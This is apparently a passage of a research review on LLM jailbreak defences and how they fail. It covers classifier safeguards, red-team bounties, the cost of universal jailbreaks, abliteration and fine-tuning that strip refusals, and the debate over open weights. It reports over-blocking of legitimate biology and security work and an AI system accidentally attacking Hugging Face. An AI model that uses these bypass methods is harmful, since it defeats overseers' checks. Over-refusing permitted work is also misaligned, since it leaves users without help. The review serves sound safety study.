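These results are strong evidence against the old way of testing, but weaker evidence about jailbreaks than the paper's title implies. Only RPO and circuit breakers were tested against requests for harmful content. The other ten were tested against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads for an innocent user. Those attacking the filters also saw each filter's confidence score, which a provider need not reveal. The team deliberately assumed a large computing budget to test whether each defence could fail, not how much computing that would take. They still recommend filters as a limited part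 of a larger defence, because filters stop unsophisticated attackers.

On a selected subset of tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded 100% of the time. Hundreds of people could contribute to the human figure, so it measures what a crowd can find rather than what a typical attacker can.

An attacker can also simply try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

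$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. With 500 attempts it is 99.3%. A defence that stops 99% of attempts may therefore delay a persistent attacker by only a few hours.

Real attempts are rarely independent. If the model refuses a request every time, the attacker gains nothing by repeating it. An attacker who learns from each failure does better than the formula predicts. The formula also assumes that failures have no consequences. If the provider closes an account after ten failed attempts, the attacker has a 9.6% chance of success per account and needs about ten accounts on average to succeed once.

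### Constitutional Classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic set out to stop only universal jailbreaks, and only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They reasoned that an attack that works only occasionally is of little use to a person without expertise, who needs most of a long series of questions answered correctly and in detail, and cannot check the answers.

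They illustrate this with a simple model of a multi-step project. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. Retrying weakens the argument considerably. With five independent attempts at each step, the attacker would have a 90% chance of getting at least one detailed answer at every step, but would still have difficulty knowing which answer to trust.

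The "constitution" is a written list of permitted kinds of content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and restricted kinds, such as instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training writes requests and answers for every category. Software then translates and rewords these and combines them with known jailbreak techniques, and another model generates further attacks. Sharma and colleagues use the resulting text to fine-tune two language models as classifiers. They can address new dangers by changing the list and generating new training data.

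One classifier reads the user's input. The other reads the reply while the model is writing it, and after every token estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. Its training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}}+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{BCE}(y,\,p_t)$$

where y is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a harmless one, pₜ is the estimate after t tokens, and BCE (binary cross-entropy) is small when the estimate agrees with y. The first term, ordinary next-token prediction, stops the classifier from drifting too far from a working language model.

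During training, pₜ gradually changes from the latest estimate to the highest estimate so far, because the service cannot resume a reply it has cut off. If the estimates for four tokens are 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.2, and the threshold is 0.6, the service stops at the third token regardless of the fourth estimate. This check continues throughout the reply, unlike a refusal that depends on the opening words.

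To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to a bug-bounty programme, and about 183 actively took part. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten test questions, and paid out $95,000 in total. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417, so they report the effort as "over 3,000" hours.

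None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's. Nine contained more than six such answers. When the judge required detail similar to the unguarded model's, no report had more than five. Many of the higher-scoring reports exploited the scoring, for example with very long answers that happened to mention enough of the expected points.

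The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a usable product. Sharma and colleagues then built a cheaper version with a longer list of permitted content and tested it on chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of automated attacks, including some that used techniques absent from its training data, from 86% to under 5%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, with a more noticeable increase for chemistry questions. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

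The hours of human testing and the low refusal rate, which the paper's abstract reports within a few lines of each other, come from different systems. Human testers attacked a version that refused 44% of traffic, while the practical version, which had the low refusal rate, had faced only automated attacks.

On a sample of the prompts from the bounty programme, the classifiers reduced harmful answers much more than safety training did. A model without safety training gave a sufficiently detailed harmful answer 16% of the time, and one with safety training 14%. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding both classifiers to 0.5%. The participants had written these prompts to get past classifiers, often by changing what they asked, which explains why even the model without safety training so rarely gave such answers. Safety training would probably make more difference on plainer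 requests.

### Exchange classifiers, cascades and probes

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported that attackers could get past the earlier system by scattering or disguising harmful content so that neither the prompt nor the reply looked harmful on its own. These methods usually made the model's answers worse, though how much worse varied widely.

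Their first change was an exchange classifier, which reads each part of the reply together with the prompt. A reply full of code words may look innocent by itself but not next to the message that defined them. The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run than the old pair of classifiers, because a larger model had to read the replies.

A cascade brings the cost down. A small classifier reads everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one, which makes the decision. If the small one costs c₁ per exchange, the large one c₂, and a fraction f goes on to the second stage, the average cost is

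$$c_1+f\,c_2$$

The small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic to it, so together they used an average of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the large one on all traffic. Newer models and more efficient software reduced this further. The small classifier can raise many false alarms because an alarm only sends the traffic to the large classifier for another check.

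In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe, which needs no separate language model. It takes the activations that the guarded model has already computed for a token and forms a weighted sum:

$$z_t=w\cdot\psi_t+b$$

where ψₜ holds the activations from all layers, w and b are learned, and a high z means probable harm. For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each, this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small external classifier with four billion parameters takes about eight billion.

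Training a probe to judge unfinished replies raises a difficulty. The label describes the whole exchange, but a harmful reply may begin with several harmless sentences, and a plain loss would teach the probe to suspect those too. Cunningham and colleagues average z over 16 tokens, so that a single odd token cannot raise an alarm, and then weight the loss at each position by

$$w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s}e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

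where z̄ is the averaged score and τ controls how sharply the weights favour high scores. With τ = 1 and scores of −2, 0 and 3 at three positions, the weights are 0.006, 0.047 and 0.947. The probe can call the opening harmless at almost no penalty, provided it recognises the harmful part when that arrives. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalises any confident false alarm.

The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two scores. This works better than combining two external classifiers because the probe and the classifier make fewer of the same mistakes. Anthropic ran the system alongside real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month. Red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it.

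The table compares the four designs. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Cost relative to the old pair | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
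| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The savings are large and easy to verify, but the gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. At the old pair's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four serious vulnerabilities on average, and there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final refusal rate with the 0.38% of 2025, but their rebuilt version of the old pair refused only 0.073%.

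No attack from the bounty programme got either of the last two systems to answer all eight questions fully. However, Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the programme used automated tools and substantial effort to find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade.

### How much effort an expert needs

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests the safeguards of leading models in cooperation with their developers. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the Institute said it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The forbidden answers these jailbreaks extracted were about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

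An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack on one leading system's biological safeguards. For another leading system, released six months later, an expert needed more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and had to invent a new attack. The Institute expects a novice to take far longer.

This measures a defence better than a success rate on old prompts does, because the expert adapts to each system. But it compares only two systems, in one of the most heavily defended subjects, so it doesn't show a 40-fold improvement across the industry. The UK AI Security Institute found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some very recent models, and that the same model was often much easier to break on subjects other than biology.

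More capable models were not reliably safer. In data from a public attack competition, scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. A stronger model can be easier to attack if its monitor handles fewer languages or encodings than the model does, as Wei and colleagues warned in 2023. The Institute attributes good safeguards mostly to the effort a company puts into them.

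In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a fully automated way to produce universal jailbreaks. The institute believes it was the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. Hours of human effort are therefore no longer a sufficient measure of a safeguard's strength, because a defence that withstands long human effort may still fail against many automated attempts.

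In mid-2026, some developers' models were still much harder to jailbreak than others. FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions to estimate the cost of reliably getting help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, but defeating those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300 per model.

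### Claude Fable 5 and the fallback to a weaker model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Claude Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards and is open only to selected partners. At launch, when a classifier flagged certain requests to Fable 5 about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation (copying a model by training on its output), they went to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 instead of simply being refused, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

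With this fallback, honest users still get an answer after a false alarm, so Anthropic could block far more than it considered dangerous. It calls the extra blocked requests a "safety margin" because they are probably harmless but too close to harmful ones for the classifier to separate safely. Early figures in SecurityWeek showed that at least 95% of sessions ran without any fallback. Some users were affected much more heavily, since Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked.

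In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in its tests. Questions about symptoms or laboratory results then usually reached Fable 5, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so professional biologists still could not use Fable 5 for much of their work.

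Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models because of a much smaller finding. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to demonstrate how to exploit one of them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

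According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also raises more false alarms in ordinary programming. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

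The dispute was partly about what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic has since worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale that rates a jailbreak's severity from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how far the jailbreak takes someone beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use and how easy it is to obtain. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw just before then would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would rate 0 today because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

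Such a scale could prevent another suspension over a minor finding, but a developer that also applies it has an interest in low ratings. Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, claimed to have obtained useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives from Fable 5. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the published material did not demonstrate a jailbreak of its safety systems. An independent reviewer would need to see the model's full replies to settle such a disagreement.

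### Is it enough to make misuse slow and detectable?

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* argues for accepting imperfect safeguards. The company suspects that no provider can currently stop every jailbreak, and expects someone to eventually find a universal one for Fable 5. It aims to keep ordinary jailbreaks narrow, make universal ones very expensive, and monitor use closely enough to shut down successful attacks. For this reason, it keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days. It also charges for some requests that its classifiers block, which it says is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards.

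The opposing argument rests on Sharma and colleagues' own definition of a universal jailbreak as one that in effect turns a model into one without safeguards. An attacker who finds one can reuse or share it without repeating the search. If one expert spends 100 hours finding a universal jailbreak and 1,000 people use it, the effort averages six minutes per person. Nasr and colleagues similarly do not call a defence secure if a day's computing on ordinary hardware can overcome it.

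Which argument is stronger depends mainly on how long a jailbreak keeps working after someone finds it. If attackers post it publicly, the provider can see it too, and in the Amazon case Anthropic trained and deployed a response in under three weeks. A small group that shares nothing and needs only a few days of answers is harder to catch, because the provider would have to find, in its records, conversations that its classifiers had already labeled harmless. None of the red-teaming described above measured how often or how quickly that happens, so the "detectable" part of Anthropic's argument has much less evidence than the "slow" part.

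Even a temporary delay can be valuable. The UK AI Security Institute describes an "adaptation buffer", a period in which governments and defenders can prepare for a dangerous capability before it becomes cheap and widespread. The length of that period depends on more than the best-defended model, because an attacker who cannot break Fable 5 can turn to a competitor with weaker safeguards or wait for an open-weight model of similar ability. The Institute estimated that open models lag closed ones by four to eight months.

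## What a model can do once its refusals are gone, and who uses such models (2025 and 2026)

A model that no longer refuses may still give bad answers. Souly and colleagues found that the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals tended to produce the worst replies. But they needed a judge to grade the answers, and few people can tell whether instructions for a weapon would work. Outside testers also rarely have a copy of the model without safety training, so they can't see how much better that copy's answers would have been.

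### The jailbreak tax

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions whose answers were known. They used a system prompt to tell some Llama 3.1 models not to answer maths or biology questions, and fine-tuned others to refuse them. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school maths problems to mention subjects such as bombs or drug trafficking, which triggered the model's own refusals. They then tried eight attacks and checked whether the answers were correct.

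The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's accuracy that an attack costs:

$$\text{tax}=\frac{A_{\text{base}}-A_{\text{jailbroken}}}{A_{\text{base}}}$$

The tax is the relative drop in accuracy from the original model, before it was trained to refuse the questions, to the jailbroken model. The jailbroken model's accuracy covers only the questions it answered. If accuracy falls from 90% to 45%, the tax is 50%, no matter how many questions the jailbroken model still refused.

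Llama 3.1 70B solved 93.9% of the school maths problems in GSM8K before it was trained to refuse them. PAIR, an attack that rewrites the request, got past the refusals but cut the model's accuracy by as much as 91%, to about 8%. Fine-tuning and many-shot prompting reduced accuracy only slightly, so the refusal training had left the model's abilities intact and the loss came from particular attacks. An attack's success rate did not predict how much accuracy the model lost.

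PAIR and a related attack, TAP, got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer over 99% of the reworded problems, but its accuracy fell by up to 26%. Nikolić and colleagues measured the drop against the model's accuracy on versions of the problems about unicorns and magic potions, so strange subject matter alone does not explain it.

PAIR probably reduces accuracy partly by damaging the question, since a rewritten problem can lose a number or a condition. The researchers told TAP's rewriting model not to change the question, but Llama 3.1 70B still lost more than 40% of its accuracy on the hardest competition problems under TAP. For most attacks, the loss was similarly high across models from 8 to 405 billion parameters.

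### Smaller losses in newer models

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic found the opposite trend in newer models. They tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of harmless multiple-choice science questions, mostly about biology. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy when jailbroken. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when it could reason at length. A model that normally scores 80% would score about 54% after the first loss and about 74% after the second.

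The choice of attacks explains part of the disagreement. The most damaging attacks in the earlier study rewrote the request, which can remove details, such as a number, that even a more capable model can't restore. Zhu and colleagues instead changed each question by a fixed rule, usually a code, so a model capable enough to decode it still had the whole question. When they examined transcripts from three models, accuracy closely tracked success at decoding, and Opus 4.5 could read some codes that Haiku 4.5 couldn't.

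The newer study's scoring also assumes a skilled attacker. Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking each question and reported the best result for each jailbreak and test. Someone who doesn't already know the answers would have trouble telling which way of asking works best.

The loss of accuracy also depends on the task. Averaged over the models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 21.8% on the test that needed the most reasoning and by 12.0% on the one that needed the least. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals lost 40%. A jailbreak that does little harm to a factual answer may therefore still ruin a long piece of work.

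Most of the 28 jailbreaks do not get past Anthropic's current classifiers, so the average loss mainly describes attacks that would fail against the deployed service. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack from the UK AI Security Institute, does get past them. On 25 harmful biology prompts, it evaded the classifier 92% to 100% of the time across three protected models. Opus 4.6 lost only 2% of its accuracy under this attack. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on jailbreaks degrading a model's answers when they argue that the model is safe. They tested only Claude models and assumed that results on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones.

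### Fine-tuning and abliteration compared

An attacker who changes the weights can ask in plain language, which avoids the drawbacks of a complicated prompt. The LoRA attacks of 2023 hardly changed MMLU scores. *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (Halloran, 2026) compared fine-tuning with abliteration on six models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, three of them reasoning models. The fine-tuning method was jailbreak-tuning, which FAR.AI had used against hosted services. Here, 2% of the training examples were harmful.

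The table shows averages over the six models.

| Test | Original | Jailbreak-tuning | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (StrongREJECT) | 74% | 31% | 32% |
| Requests for help with cyberattacks that got useful help | 82% | 87% | 92% |
| Success at jailbreaking another model | 56% | 53% | 67% |
| Summaries with factual errors | 34% | 76% | 33% |
| Score for following exact instructions (IFEval) | 66% | 36% | 67% |
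| Knowledge (MMLU) | 69% | 61% | 67% |

The two methods removed about the same number of refusals, but the fine-tuned models made far more factual errors and often failed to follow instructions. On seven general tests, the fine-tuned models lost an average of 13.4% of their original scores, while the abliterated models lost 2.2%. Halloran concludes that abliteration is the more dangerous method.

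That may be true for this training recipe but not for fine-tuning in general. The other 98% of the training data was book passages for the model to continue, and repeated training on such text could weaken a chat model's ability to follow instructions even without harmful examples. The original models also helped with 82% of the cyberattack requests, which left little room for either method to raise that rate. Russinovich and colleagues had found the reverse ranking on GPT-OSS-20B, where their single-prompt training scored far higher than abliteration on StrongREJECT.

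Halloran also trained the abliterated models on ordinary instructions, which reduced their success at attacking other models by an average of 37.5%. This offers little protection against an attacker, because the attacker can keep the copy from before that training.

### The gap grows with the model

The safety gap is the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. FAR.AI's *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* measures dangerous capability as

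$$\text{effective dangerous capability}=\text{accuracy}\times\text{compliance}$$

where accuracy is the share of hazardous multiple-choice questions the model gets right, and compliance measures how readily it answers dangerous requests. Suppose a small model has an accuracy of 40% and a large one 70%, and removing the safeguards raises compliance from 5% to 95% in both. The small model's capability rises from 0.02 to 0.38, and the large model's from 0.035 to 0.665. The gap is therefore 0.36 for the small model and 0.63 for the large one, although both lost the same share of their refusals.

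FAR.AI found this pattern for chemistry in Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. Larger models knew more, and both fine-tuning and abliteration made them much more willing to share what they knew. The accompanying paper, *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, extends the comparison to Qwen 2.5 models and to cybersecurity, and reports that the gap between the original and modified models widens with scale.

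The product of compliance and accuracy is only a rough index. It isn't the share of requests that get a correct answer, because FAR.AI measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions but compliance on a smaller set reworded to be open-ended. Guessing alone would also give an accuracy of about 25%. But the trend makes sense if refusal training hides knowledge without removing it. Filtering the pretraining data, as in *Deep Ignorance*, is a way to reduce the knowledge a model has left to uncover.

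Open-weight models released in 2026 contain far more knowledge than Llama 3. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, rated the Chinese model's cyber capabilities as similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, recent open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

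Z.ai announced the next version, GLM-5.3, in August 2026. The company considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes.

The added protection appears to have been weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to bypass the released model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but they also cite a CAISI assessment that ranked GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

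Vonk (2026) summarises Anthropic's other results in *Open weights, no brakes*. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release. Removing GLM-5.3's safeguards cost about $1,200, far more than the few dollars it took for Llama 3 but still cheap for a criminal group.

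### Who shares and sells modified models

Most users don't have to pay even that, because other people publish modified models. In July 2026, the website Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 open-weight models labelled as having had their safeguards removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The count relies on the uploaders' labels, so it does not show how many of the models answer harmful requests, how many are copies of one another, or how many people use them.

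Hugging Face prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without refusals does not necessarily break that rule, since its maker may have had no such purpose. In early October the company removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised for offensive cyber operations. It left up another modified GLM-5.3 from the same account, which its maker said refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and kept others.

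Companies also sell access to such models. At the end of August 2026, a start-up launched a modified GLM-5.3 for offensive cybersecurity, red-teaming and testing AI agents, according to 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際* (2026). The company says its models still won't write about child sexual abuse or self-harm. Its intended customers appear to be developers frustrated by the caution of models such as Claude Fable 5.

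Some of that frustration is justified. DeepLearning.AI's *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* reports that when an OpenAI system accidentally attacked Hugging Face in 2026, closed models failed to help Hugging Face defend itself, so it used GLM-5.2. Fable 5's safeguards also flagged a request from the newsletter's team to scan the team's own software for security problems. These cases show a legitimate demand for models that refuse less, but they do not show that defenders need models with every refusal removed, since Hugging Face used the ordinary GLM-5.2.

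The developer of one tool for removing refusals says most of the demand comes from legitimate research (何, 2026, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*). No usage data supports or contradicts this. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that models without refusals help professionals investigate vulnerabilities. But he told Stokel-Walker that distributing them to everyone carries an obvious risk, even though determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves.

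### Documented harm and feared harm

The best-documented harm so far was to people who downloaded the modified models. In November 2026 the security firm malspark scanned 3.27 million public model repositories and found five "uncensored" models rigged to infect their users' computers. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that they had been downloaded 2,428 times by 27 November. Fewer people were probably infected, because two of the models, which accounted for 1,946 of those downloads, did not contain the instruction that triggers the malware until 26 November.

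Moon (2026), in *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*, reports that researchers found image models on the site that generate sexual images of people without their consent. Such models can cause harm without anyone having removed a trained refusal, so they provide little evidence about the attacks on language models.

There is much less public evidence of serious cyberattacks using such models. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that by 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights were released, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Later that month, companies disclosed a series of critical software flaws. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes this as when the cyber risks of AI started to materialise. But these disclosures are not evidence that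 anyone used an open model in an attack, let alone one whose refusals had been removed.

The absence of known cases is weak evidence of safety, because misuse of a downloaded model is hard to detect. Anthropic was able to document criminals and spies using AI agents to break into networks because they were using Claude on its own service. Saxe warns in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that groups running open models privately could work in the same way without a provider watching. Investigators may find traces of an attack on the victim's computers without learning which model the attacker used. Some uploaders claim, for example, that their model has written working ransomware in tests, which is evidence of what the model can do but doesn't show that anyone has used it.

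### The dispute over releasing weights

The strongest argument against releasing the most capable weights is that nobody can take them back. A provider that hosts its own model can respond to a jailbreak by retraining its classifier or closing an account, but if a published model turns out to be more dangerous than expected, its developer can only make the next one safer. Developers deciding whether to release weights therefore have to allow for attacks that nobody has invented yet, and GLM-5.3 suggests that open models now have dangerous skills that such attacks could expose. Holding back the most capable models also gives defenders time. Anthropic says that limiting access to Claude Mythos Preview let selected partners find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before attackers had a comparable model.

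Supporters of open release ask how much danger one more open model adds. A 2024 paper by Kapoor, Bommasani and others, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, made this marginal risk the central question. If an attacker could get the same help from a search engine, an older open model or a jailbroken closed one, withholding the new weights prevents little harm. 4o4-ai's *Claude Mythos and misguided open weight fearmongering* summarises Lambert's further argument that downloading weights isn't enough to reproduce a model's real-world effect, because the user also needs computing power and tools. GLM-5.3, for example, has 320 billion parameters, too many for an ordinary home computer.

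Open weights also have benefits. Researchers needed them to find the refusal direction, to test adversarial suffixes properly and to show that tamper-resistant models fail. Businesses can run and adapt open models themselves, usually at lower cost. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) reports that Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open weights.

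Both sides of the debate over open-weight models have money at stake. Lawfare cites a source close to the Trump administration who said that leading AI labs or their allies lobby for a ban on these models every three to five months. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants more American open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them and has agreed to buy Hugging Face.

The marginal risk of an open model depends on how well closed models are protected, and their protection has changed since 2024. When simple prompts defeated every hosted model, an open model with its refusals removed gave attackers little they didn't already have. Some hosted models now withstand expert attacks for long periods, so a comparable open model adds more risk. But the change is uneven, and in 2026 FAR.AI defeated the safeguards of two leading closed models for under $300 each, less than the reported cost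 of removing GLM-5.3's. Someone who removes an open model's safeguards pays only once, however, and no provider can later repair them or cut off access.

This makes the case against release strongest for the few open models that approach the frontier in a dangerous subject, and weak for the thousands of smaller ones. Even for those few, withholding a model would probably only gain time. If open models follow closed ones by four to seven months, another company would soon release something similar. A Lawfare commentary calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors an unwinnable battle and urges governments to concentrate on securing their systems. Andrew Arditi, whose team found the refusal direction, wants research into ways to let users customise a model without removing nearly all its limits.

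### What the law asks of people who modify models

US federal policy did not require developers to build particular safeguards into their models as of September 2026, according to 商傳媒. The Trump administration's voluntary framework of August 2026 asks leading developers for safety checks before release but does not cover open-source models. Someone who removes a model's refusals therefore breaks no federal rule about safeguards, although laws against hacking and fraud still apply to how people use the modified model. A model's licence can also permit the removal. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone modify and redistribute the model, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

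In the European Union, a person who modifies a general-purpose model can legally become its provider, with a provider's duties. European Commission guidelines issued in July 2025 suggest that this happens when the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Abliteration and small fine-tuning runs use a tiny fraction of that, so the people who remove refusals would normally fall outside the rule.
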